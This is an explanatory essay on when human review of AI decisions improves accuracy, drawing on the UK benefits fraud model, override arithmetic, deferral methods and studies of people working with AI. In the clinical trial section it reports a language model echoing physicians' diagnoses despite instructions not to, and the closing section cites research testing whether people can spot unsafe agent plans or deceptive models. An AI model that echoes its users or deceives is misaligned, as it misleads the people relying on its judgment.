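# When human review of AI decisions improves outcomes and when it only shifts blame

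## What is a person who reviews an AI decision there to do?

Human review of AI decisions means giving a person the power to approve, change or reject an AI system's output, before or after it takes effect. Benefit agencies, hospitals, courts and armed forces all use some version of it, mostly where a mistake could deprive someone of money, health or liberty. This is commonly called having "a human in the loop", a phrase that *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) applies to anyone who takes part in a particular algorithmic decision. The paper cites a count of more than forty government policies that require some kind of human involvement. It also criticizes policymakers who require a human in the loop for rarely specifying what they want that person to do, which makes it impossible to tell whether the person has done it.

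The reviewer is the person who holds this power. An override is a decision by the reviewer against the system's recommendation. The provider is the organisation that builds the system and the deployer is the one that uses it, though one organisation can be both.

### From a claim to a decision

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people who are on low incomes or out of work. New claimants who cannot cover their bills while they wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. A machine-learning model screens the requests for fraud, and DWP outlines the process in *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

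A hypothetical claimant has lost his job, moved house and asked for £400 towards the rent. The model, which its developers trained on the outcomes of earlier requests, uses data from his claim to estimate the probability that his request is fraudulent. DWP does not disclose the details of that data, but in this example something in his claim resembles past frauds and his score is high. According to an article in the magazine Counsel, requests that score above a threshold go to DWP staff. An employee looks at all the available and relevant information and approves or declines the payment. If she declines it, he can appeal or ask again. If his score had been below the threshold, DWP would have paid him automatically unless another of its fraud controls had flagged him.

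The model's recommendation gives DWP's employee unusually little information. She doesn't see a score, as a judge who consults a risk tool does, and nobody tells her that the model picked the case. DWP also mixes requests from a randomised control group into her queue, which it describes as a guard against human bias. The model in effect only flags a request for review, and when she pays one that it rated as high-risk, she overrides it without knowing.

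The threshold also limits which mistakes she can correct. She can clear an honest claimant whom the model flagged, but she sees a fraudulent request with a low score only if it falls into the random sample.

### Where a person can enter

The employee approves cases one at a time, and a flagged request does not proceed until she acts. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this role to a gate. They contrast it with a switch, a person who watches a system that runs by default and can step in to stop or alter what it does. They call the gate a human in the loop and the switch a human on the loop. An older scale of automation treats the two as neighbouring steps, since at one level the computer acts if a person approves and at the next it acts unless the person vetoes in time. Baum and Laux think the scale hides a difference in kind. In practice, if the reviewer is absent,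 decisions pile up under the first arrangement and all go through under the second.

People can also review many decisions together, after the fact. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), used a year of requests to compare how often the model flagged each group with how often employees then declined the flagged requests. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, yet employees declined flagged requests from both groups at an equivalent rate. It also flagged some age groups more often even though a smaller share of their flags were correct. The department decided to retrain the model. A reviewer looking at a single request could not have seen either pattern, but retraining doesn't help a claimant whose rent money is already late, only those who apply afterward.

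People have to exercise some control before the system runs. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to intervene, although a person can set the brake's sensitivity beforehand. Whoever chose the threshold for advances exercised this kind of control.

An appeal comes last and again concerns a single case. The claimant can give his side, perhaps to someone who learns things that the first employee did not know. Appeals mostly correct wrongful refusals, though, because a fraudster whom DWP paid has no reason to appeal. The claimant also has to know what he is arguing against. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, who argues that people can exercise their rights only if they know that an automated tool was used in the decision.

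*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every case as the strongest but slowest form of control, and review of aggregate results as able to handle high volume but late to find harm to individuals. It recommends combining these forms according to the stakes, with case-by-case approval for large sums or vulnerable people.

### Four jobs

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for having a human in the loop, some of which have little to do with better decisions. A person may be there to slow a process down, to preserve a job, or to show that someone took action on automation. Four roles matter most for whether review is worth having.

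The reviewer's most straightforward job is to catch cases the system got wrong on the facts it had. If the model flagged our tenant because of a mistyped date in his claim, an attentive employee could spot the mistake in the file.

A reviewer may instead be there to add information the system lacks, because a system can make the best possible use of its data and still be wrong about a particular person. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if needed. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse a transfusion should question the estimate, however good it is for patients in general. In the tenant's case, the missing information might come from a phone call to his new landlord.

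A reviewer may also have to decide between values. Two employees can agree on every fact about the tenant, including a one-in-five chance of fraud, and still disagree about whether that chance justifies holding back his rent. More data won't settle that disagreement. Some corrections for bias are also value judgments, because a result can be statistically accurate and still be unfair by a society's standards. In DWP's process, whoever set the threshold has already made much of this choice for the employee.

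A reviewer can also be there to answer for the decision, which means signing it, giving reasons for it, dealing with any complaint and taking the consequences if it was wrong.

A person can do this last job without doing any of the others. Imagine a supervisor who approves 500 benefit decisions at the end of each day with one click and cannot open the files. Her name is on every decision, so she must answer for all of them, though she could not check, add to or weigh any of them. This is nominal review, meaning formal approval by someone who has no practical chance of changing the wrong decisions. Baum and Laux hold that a person who clicks "approve" on every case without genuine judgment has not become an overseer. An organisation can make a reviewer answerable by putting her name on a form, but it has to give her time, training and access if she is to catch errors, add facts and weigh values.

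### Control, responsibility, blame and liability

A reviewer has control over a decision if she can recognise that it is wrong and can change it. She lacks control if she has an override button but no case file, or if she sees the mistake but the software will not accept a correction. Crootof and colleagues write that a person with the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision might legitimately be held responsible for it, which is much the same test. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) borrows a slightly different list from earlier work: understanding of the system, the self-control to act on one's own judgment, the power to intervene effectively, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. Self-control and intentions affect whether a person will change a wrong decision more than whether she could.

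A reviewer can have more or less control over a decision, and there is no agreed threshold for how much is enough. Green (2021) observes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that policies reject rubber-stamping but offer no standard for judging whether a given form of oversight is meaningful.

Responsibility is a duty, held in advance, to make sure that a decision is right and to account for it. Blame comes afterwards, when other people judge that a harm was someone's fault. Legal liability is narrower and means that a court or regulator can make a person or an organisation pay, or impose a penalty. One often applies without another. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake although nobody thinks the employer did anything wrong, and a public scandal can end the career of an official whom no court would hold liable.

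Control and blame come apart as well, which gives four combinations.

| | Others blame the person | Nobody blames the person |
|---|---|---|
| **The person has control** | A physician consults decision-support software, has the time and knowledge to disagree with it, and makes a bad final call. | The designers of a ship's steering system could have made its display legible. After a collision they face no consequences. |
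| **The person lacks control** | The ship's captain faces a homicide charge after his crew could not tell which station was steering. | A benefits employee never sees a fraudulent request that the model scored as low-risk. Nobody faults her when it goes through. |

The two naval entries come from one event, the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which Crootof and colleagues retell. The bridge had touchscreen controls, and the notice showing which station controlled the steering was so small that neither of the two helmsmen realised the wrong station had control. The ship turned unexpectedly and seemed impossible to steer. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him. No one who had developed or deployed the technology faced any known consequences, and the Navy later committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system.

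A captain commands the whole ship, so he had some control, and how he ran his bridge is open to argument. But he had very little control over an unrecognised transfer of steering in the minutes when it mattered, and the people who could have prevented the confusion months earlier were elsewhere. The scholar Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in his position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash.

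### Whom review protects

Organisations that put a person in charge of AI decisions usually claim that the person protects the people affected. DWP describes the human decision on advances as "the ultimate safeguard", and a spokesperson told Trendall's publication that "Real people always make the final call". According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department has given a similar assurance about a newer model, on trial in 2026, that helps select existing Universal Credit claims for checks.

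Michigan offers some support for the claim. Its unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues recount that a later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 per cent of the fraud allegations were mistaken. The gap is large, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even with review, nearly half of the accusations were false, and a person's involvement lent them credibility.

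Others claim that human review often protects the system and its owner. Chiodo and colleagues argue that review intended to protect society can end up shielding the system, because the human takes on the accountability and a faulty system stays in use. FedScoop's opinion article *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* argues that a reviewer in an American federal agency can satisfy the formal requirement while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system.

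Outsiders cannot easily tell which claim fits the employees who handle advances. In a letter to MPs, DWP reported that staff had reviewed and rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, which saved less than £5 million. But DWP withheld the scale of the model's use in its December 2025 record, and without the number of flagged requests, outsiders cannot work out how many honest claimants the employees paid despite a flag. In its fairness assessment, DWP also counted a flag as correct whenever an employee declined the payment, even if the refusal was wrong.

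Both claims can be true of the same office, and of the same employee in different cases. One way to tell which applies is to ask what would change without her. She is protecting honest claimants if they would lose their money, and protecting DWP if the same people would be paid but DWP would have nobody to blame when something went wrong.

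## When can a second look by a person make decisions more accurate?

A reviewer corrects some of the AI's wrong recommendations and overturns some of its right ones. Her effect on accuracy is the number of errors she corrects minus the number she introduces. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay a claim, three numbers are enough to calculate it.

### Corrected and spoiled decisions

Let a be the system's accuracy, the share of its decisions that are right. The reviewer's catch rate, h, is the share of the system's wrong decisions that she overrides. Her false-override rate, f, is the share of its right decisions that she overrides. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong decision always makes it right, and overriding a right one always makes it wrong. She therefore corrects (1 − a)h of all cases and spoils af of them, so review changes accuracy by

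(1 − a)h − af

Review helps only if this is above zero, which means that

h/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct decisions the system makes for each wrong one. The left-hand side is how many times more likely the reviewer is to override a wrong decision than a correct one.

Take a reviewer who catches half of the system's errors and wrongly overrides 3 per cent of its right decisions. This is what she does to 1,000 cases from systems of different accuracy:

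| System accuracy | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Net change | h/f needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 24 | +76 | 4 |
| 90% | 50 | 27 | +23 | 9 |
| 95% | 25 | 28.5 | −3.5 | 19 |
| 99% | 5 | 29.7 | −24.7 | 99 |

The reviewer's h/f is about 17 in every row. She raises the accuracy of the system that is 90 per cent accurate to 92.3 per cent, but lowers that of the 99 per cent system to about 96.5 per cent. Her review would leave accuracy unchanged if the system were right about 94.3 per cent of the time.

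In practice, people's overrides can introduce more errors than they correct, even with much weaker systems. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets of people making judgments with AI advice, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. People initially disagreed with the AI when it was right in 21 per cent of all cases, and took its advice in only 34 per cent of those. They disagreed with it when it was wrong in another 13 per cent of all cases, and kept their own answer in 80 per cent of those.

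Those figures imply a catch rate of roughly 45 per cent and a false-override rate of roughly 18 per cent, if nobody overrode advice they already agreed with. The ratio between the two rates is 2.5, below the 3.3 or so needed for review to improve on a system that is 77 per cent accurate. People with the last word would have been right in about 73.5 per cent of cases, more often than they were unaided but less often than the AI alone. This is a rough calculation from averages over very different tasks, and the meta-analysis in the next section gives a broader picture.

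### Why a better system needs a more discerning reviewer

If an AI system is right 99 per cent of the time, its reviewer has 99 chances to spoil a decision for every chance to correct one. Even if she catches half of the errors, overriding more than one in 198 of the right decisions will make accuracy worse. Overriding less often would spoil fewer right decisions, but she would also catch fewer errors.

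Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing this trade-off with signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity to errors from their response bias. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell errors from correct outputs. Response bias is their tendency to report an error, given the evidence they perceive. The paper applies both ideas to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, though someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

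Imagine that each case gives the reviewer some impression that the system has gone wrong. The impression is stronger on average when the system really is wrong, but the two groups overlap, and she overrides whenever the impression passes a certain bar. Her response bias is the height of the bar. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of the same width,

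d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations above or below the average. For a catch rate of 50 per cent and a false-override rate of 3 per cent, d′ is about 1.9.

Suppose she keeps that sensitivity but sets her threshold for overriding at the best level for a system that is 99 per cent accurate. She now catches about 7 per cent of the errors and spoils about 4 right decisions in 10,000. She overrides roughly one case in 1,000, and is right two times in three. Accuracy no longer falls, but it rises by only about 3 decisions in 10,000. To an outsider she would look much like someone who approves everything without reading it, even though she is making the best use of the sensitivity she has.

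A reviewer can make more accurate decisions by getting better at telling good advice from bad. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists several obstacles to noticing the relevant cues, including badly designed interfaces, too little time, and lapses in attention, motivation or training. In other cases, the larger problem is how readily the reviewer accepts the AI's advice. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87 per cent of the time. They could have become much more accurate by accepting more of its advice, even without getting better at judging which advice was good.

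The reviewer's sensitivity may also fall as the system improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so highly accurate output can cost more to verify. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. If so, the bottom row of the table above overstates the benefit of review, because it assumes that the reviewer still catches half of the errors when there are only ten in 1,000 cases.

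### When some mistakes cost more than others

So far every mistake has counted the same. Let G be the average gain from correcting a wrong decision, L the average loss from spoiling a right one, and k the cost of reviewing one case. Review is then worthwhile if

(1 − a)hG > afL + k

Suppose software reads scans and clears patients who appear healthy, and 99 per cent of its clearances are right. A radiologist with the same catch rate and false-override rate as before rechecks 1,000 cleared scans. She finds 5 of the 10 tumours the software missed but recalls about 30 healthy patients, so accuracy falls to 96.5 per cent, as in the table.

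Suppose that finding a tumour early is worth £50,000, an unnecessary recall costs £200 and each reading costs £10. For every 1,000 cleared scans, her review then gains £250,000 and costs about £16,000. It would be worth paying for as long as finding a tumour early was worth more than about £3,200. An organisation that judged her by average accuracy would remove her and miss the five extra tumours she finds in every 1,000 cleared scans.

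Unequal stakes can also be a reason against review. If the software flagged likely tumours and the radiologist could dismiss its flags, each wrong dismissal would send home a patient with cancer, doing more harm than a correct dismissal would prevent.

The choice between a person and a system can depend on how heavily each kind of error counts, even when everyone agrees on the error rates. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compared decisions by judges who didn't see a pretrial risk score with decisions based on the score alone. The score produced more false alarms. For missed court dates, the judges did better if a false alarm counted at least 1.63 times as heavily as a missed risk. For new violent crimes, they did better if it counted at least 0.35 times as heavily. Because no judge in this comparison used the score, it doesn't measure the effect of review.

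### How a less accurate reviewer can still help

Suppose the system is right 90 per cent of the time, a reviewer working alone is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. She is right and the system is wrong in 8 per cent of cases, and the reverse is true in 18 per cent. The final decisions are 80 per cent accurate if she always follows her own judgment and 90 per cent accurate if she always defers to the system.

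A reviewer can be more accurate with the system than either would be alone if she knows when to keep her own answer. Suppose that when the two disagree, she keeps it 60 per cent of the time if she is right but only 5 per cent of the time if she is wrong. She then corrects 4.8 per cent of all cases and spoils 0.9 per cent, which raises accuracy from the system's 90 per cent to 93.9 per cent. This improvement over both the person and the system alone is called complementarity.

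Berger and colleagues use a model that makes the two requirements explicit. In the notation used here, with p for the reviewer's accuracy when she works alone,

h = p × (share of wrong advice that she rejects when she disagrees with it)

f = (1 − p) × (share of right advice that she rejects when she disagrees with it)

To catch an error, the reviewer has to reach the right answer herself and keep it when the system gives a different one. In the model, her mistakes are assumed to be independent of the system's. If both tend to misread the same blurred scans, there are fewer cases in which she is right and the system is wrong. If she is wrong every time the system is, she can't correct any of its errors, however much or little she trusts her own judgment.

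### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of when a person should overrule a formula. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, he imagined an equation that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given night. Even if the equation is good, anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore its prediction. Broken legs are too rare for the equation to include, but a person can tell without statistics that the professor will probably stay home.

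Most reasons for an override are weaker than that. A benefits employee may feel a claimant sounds evasive, or a doctor may think a patient looks too well for her test results. These impressions might be informative, but they are common, open to interpretation and only loosely connected to the outcome. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to depart from a statistical prediction find too many exceptions, so more of their changes are wrong than right. Their false-override rate is too high given the accuracy of the formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding more sparingly, though nobody had yet tested this adequately.

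People sometimes override a tool in the right cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied workers who screened calls about possible child abuse or neglect with the help of a risk score. The tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. Some wrong scores were high enough to make an investigation the default, but the workers sent only 57 per cent of those cases forward. They were less likely to override when the high score was correct. When the displayed score was far too low, they still picked out high-risk cases.

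The workers could do this because they had other evidence, from the call itself or from administrative records. It also helped that the faulty scores were sometimes badly wrong. The study gives less reason to expect that workers could improve on a correctly calculated score, the situation that worried Dawes, Faust and Meehl.

### Testing whether experts add information

An expert who is less accurate than the system may still know something useful, so comparing their accuracy can't settle whether she has anything to add. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) designed a test for whether experts have something to add and applied it to emergency physicians.

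The physicians had to decide whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals commonly assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine characteristics, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 patients and treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and then need readmission.

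Judged that way, the physicians' decisions were unimpressive. They admitted 86 per cent of patients, and 55 per cent of their decisions were right. A simple rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 per cent of the time, and would have admitted 98 per cent of the patients who turned out to need it, compared with the physicians' 99 per cent.

The test is meant to show whether physicians can distinguish between patients who have the same values for all nine characteristics in the score. Let X be those characteristics, Y the outcome and Ŷ the physician's decision. If physicians have no useful information beyond X, then Y and Ŷ are independent given X, which means that the physician's decision doesn't help predict the outcome once we know X. The test checks for this independence in four steps.

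1. Pair patients whose nine characteristics are the same, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, flip a coin to decide whether to swap the physicians' two decisions.
3. Count how many decisions are now wrong.
4. Repeat this many times and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

The shuffled decisions did much worse than the real ones. If the physicians had no extra information, the two should have done about equally well. In 1,000 pairs of identical patients, swapping the decisions would have increased errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in 2. In the remaining pairs, a swap changed nothing because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. A result this lopsided would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tries.

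So the physicians were using information that the score lacked. They may have considered whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse but aren't part of the score. The result applies to any algorithm that uses only those nine characteristics, however sophisticated. An algorithm with access to more of the patient's record might capture some of what the physicians knew.

The test also does not account for decisions that affect the outcome they are supposed to predict, for example if patients receive a treatment partly because they are in hospital. Alur and colleagues think this risk is smaller here because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on urgent treatment. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for complementarity, because a physician with useful information can still override the algorithm so often that she makes the decisions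 worse.

Later work looked for patients for whom an expert's information matters. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) found that radiologists were no better on average than eight leading algorithms at diagnosing atelectasis, partial collapse of a lung. But in a group that made up 29.6 per cent of patients, the radiologists did better than all eight. The study used the algorithms' predictions to pick out this group, so the confidence intervals for the algorithms' performance aren't strictly valid. Still, the result suggests that experts can be worth consulting in a large set of cases even when they are no better than algorithms on average.

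### Sending a person only some of the cases

An organisation can let the system decide most cases and refer the rest to a person. This idea is old in statistics. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the trade-off between errors and rejected predictions to work by Chow in 1970.

Suppose the earlier system, which is right in 990 cases out of 1,000, marks 50 of them as uncertain, and that 8 of its 10 errors are in that group. If the same reviewer checks only those 50, she corrects 4 errors and changes about 1.3 correct decisions to wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 99 to about 99.3 per cent. Reviewing all 1,000 would take 20 times as much work and lower accuracy to 96.5 per cent.

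The same inequality applies to each case. A case should go to a person if (1 − a)hG exceeds afL + k, where a, h and f are now the chances for cases of that kind. The decision therefore depends on how well the person would do as well as on how uncertain the system is. A scan that is too blurred for the software may also be too blurred for the radiologist, and then a referral adds work without improving accuracy. *MPD²-Router* (2026), which develops a referral method for glaucoma screening, credits a 2019 paper with the argument that automation is a problem of allocating individual cases according to both human and algorithmic error.

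Researchers call methods that make this allocation "learning to defer". According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Mozannar and Sontag (2020) treated the predictor and the rule for handing cases over as a single problem. This can help because a model trained to handle every case may not be the best one for the cases that remain after others are referred to a person.

Disagreement can also trigger a referral. Berger and colleagues examined a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice decides. This procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person disagreed with wrong AI answers 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people who received advice, but agreed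 with right ones 71 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent. Because right AI answers were much more common, keeping more of them outweighed catching fewer errors. The procedure needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, as well as the first person in every case. The results were calculated by recombining judgments people had already made, so they don't show how well the procedure would work in a busy clinic.

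Whether to refer a case also depends on how much work the reviewers already have. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the burden of a referral as varying with the state of the system, because experts have limited capacity. A case that deserves a second look when reviewers are free may not deserve one when it would delay forty others. Better accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors, because the number of cases can grow too. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, an agency's applications triple while its error rate halves, leaving it with 50 per cent more harmful approvals.

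Like DWP's threshold, a referral rule prevents reviewers from seeing the mistakes the system makes with high confidence. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this problem for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of detectable errors instead of 80, only 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing flagged cases alone. The number rose to 25 when unflagged cases also received ordinary review. Even then, a flagged case received no further check if the reviewer failed to correct it.

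An organisation also has to review some unflagged cases to find out whether its referral rule works. If it learns the right answer only in the cases that a person reviews, it can go on believing that the system's confident decisions are sound, because nobody checks them. The randomised control group that DWP mixes into its employees' queue can provide this check, provided that the employees can recognise a fraudulent request.

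## Do people who review AI decisions improve them on average?

People usually make better decisions with an AI system's advice than without it. This supports giving people the advice more strongly than it supports having them review the system's decisions. A deployer that could let the system decide by itself needs to know whether human review would improve the system's decisions. In experiments so far, that has depended mostly on whether the person or the system was better at the task to begin with.

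### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together performed. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the results mostly concern something close to review.

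The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the 370 results to a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), corrected for small samples. In the table, a positive g means people and AI together did better than the baseline.

| Baseline | Hedges' g |
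|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, all experiments | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | 0.46 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

People working with AI outperformed people working alone by a fairly large margin. If scores follow a bell curve, an average performer with AI would outscore about 74 per cent of the people who worked without it. But on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

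For a deployer, the last two rows matter more than the overall average. Adding a person made the AI's decisions worse when the AI was better alone, but when the person was better alone, the two together did better than either. The overall figure of −0.23 mixes these situations and would have been different if researchers had chosen more tasks that people are good at.

One group of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks, using the same interface and pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. Accuracy at identifying birds in photographs rose from 81 per cent for people alone to 90 per cent with the AI.

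The AI made 27 mistakes in every 100 cases on both tasks. People must have corrected at least 17 of those 27 to reach 90 per cent accuracy on the bird task. On the hotel reviews, they changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected mistakes, which added a net 4 mistakes in every 100 cases.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. A reviewer also has to know the right answer to correct a wrong one, and people were barely better than chance at telling fake hotel reviews from real ones.

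The kind of task also mattered. When people chose between fixed options, as a benefits employee does, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as text or an image, the combination did slightly better (0.19), although with only 34 results this could be due to chance. Neither showing people the AI's confidence nor explaining its answer made a significant difference, though researchers had put a lot of effort into both.

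### How far these results apply

Results varied widely across experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues compared humans working with AI against the human or the AI alone, whichever did better, and estimate that about 98 per cent of the variation in this comparison was not due to sampling error. The average is therefore a poor predictor of results in any particular office.

The experiments may also differ from ordinary work in ways that matter. Some tested doctors, but others tested students or crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Some estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks and procedures researchers choose to study may not represent how organisations use AI.

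Many of the experiments also measured performance only by overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that this misses the benefit of a person who prevents rare but very serious mistakes, like the radiologist in the previous section who rechecked cleared scans.

The gain over people alone may be somewhat exaggerated, because statistical tests suggested that journals were more likely to publish experiments that found a gain. The same tests showed no sign of this bias in the comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

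Most of the AI systems were also of an older kind than today's language models. There was some reason to hope that newer studies would show better results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

### Generative AI

The evidence so far does not support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments narrowed this shortfall to −0.20.

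Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI working alone. The rest can show that people did better with AI, but not that human review improved on the AI's own decisions. When a provider cites a study in which professionals did better with its product, the study may never have tested the product without them.

In these newer experiments, AI helped people most when it outperformed them. But people who do worse than the AI are also the least able to improve its decisions by reviewing them. A hospital's doctors could therefore make much better decisions with a new system than without it, and still make worse decisions than the system would have made alone.

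The update has its own weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers did the human checks themselves, on 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different company, agreed with 90 per cent of the first-round screening decisions and 83 per cent of the later decisions about which papers to include. Many of the experiments also studied people using AI to produce something, which is less like reviewing AI decisions than the tasks in the earlier set.

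### Doctors with language models

Medicine has some of the most direct comparisons between professionals, AI and the two together. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2026) describes a trial in which 70 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they suggested diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against each, and proposed next steps. Other physicians then scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

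The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's and point out where they disagreed. One group of physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group first answered using only conventional resources, such as medical reference sites, and then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
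| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90 per cent for the AI alone. With either figure, the AI alone had the highest average, but its lead over the physicians who used it was not statistically significant. The trial included only 30 answers from the AI alone, so it can't rule out a modest difference in either direction.

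The second row comes closest to showing how advice changes a decision, because the same physicians answered before and after seeing it. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The advice helped more often than it hurt, but in about one case in twelve the physician would have done better to ignore it.

The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, its diagnoses included all three of the physician's 48 per cent of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. The AI did this despite instructions to disregard the physician's answer. If a system repeats what a doctor has just told it, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

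An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues used the same cases with ordinary GPT-4, and the physicians did much worse relative to the AI. Median scores were 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone and 76 per cent for physicians using it, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Everett and colleagues credit their better result to the redesigned system. They may be right, but their physicians also had more experience with such tools. Only 8 per cent had never used generative AI, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier trial.

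*Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* reports similar results, though on only five cases. Physicians scored an average of 29.0 alone and 33.6 with AI, while AI alone scored 33.8. The physicians' scores also varied about half as much with AI. Everett and colleagues likewise found that the AI helped most by preventing very poor answers.

Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 clinical studies in 2025. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, they found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. They also found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

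There is still little evidence on language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria by June 2025. In the two that used combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, clinicians scored about 5 percentage points higher with AI. But they calculated that the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using AI did not consistently do better than the AI.

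The physician Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 that, once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having physicians correct it is likely to make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their case, which relies partly on the 106 experiments and the review of 52 studies. One co-author runs a health AI company, and another has investments in that company and in OpenAI.

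Their argument fits the evidence for the tasks researchers have tested, but most of those tests used simulated cases, as Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge. In a written case, the AI also receives a history, an examination and test results that someone has already collected and organized. Everett and colleagues note that their physicians never had to gather this information, although gathering it is a central part of diagnosis.

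### Catching a newer model's mistakes

Some recent experiments measure how often people are right when a model is wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people answer 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. The most common answer from three people on each question was right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet.

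People and Sonnet often made different mistakes. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 per cent of questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78 per cent of the time.

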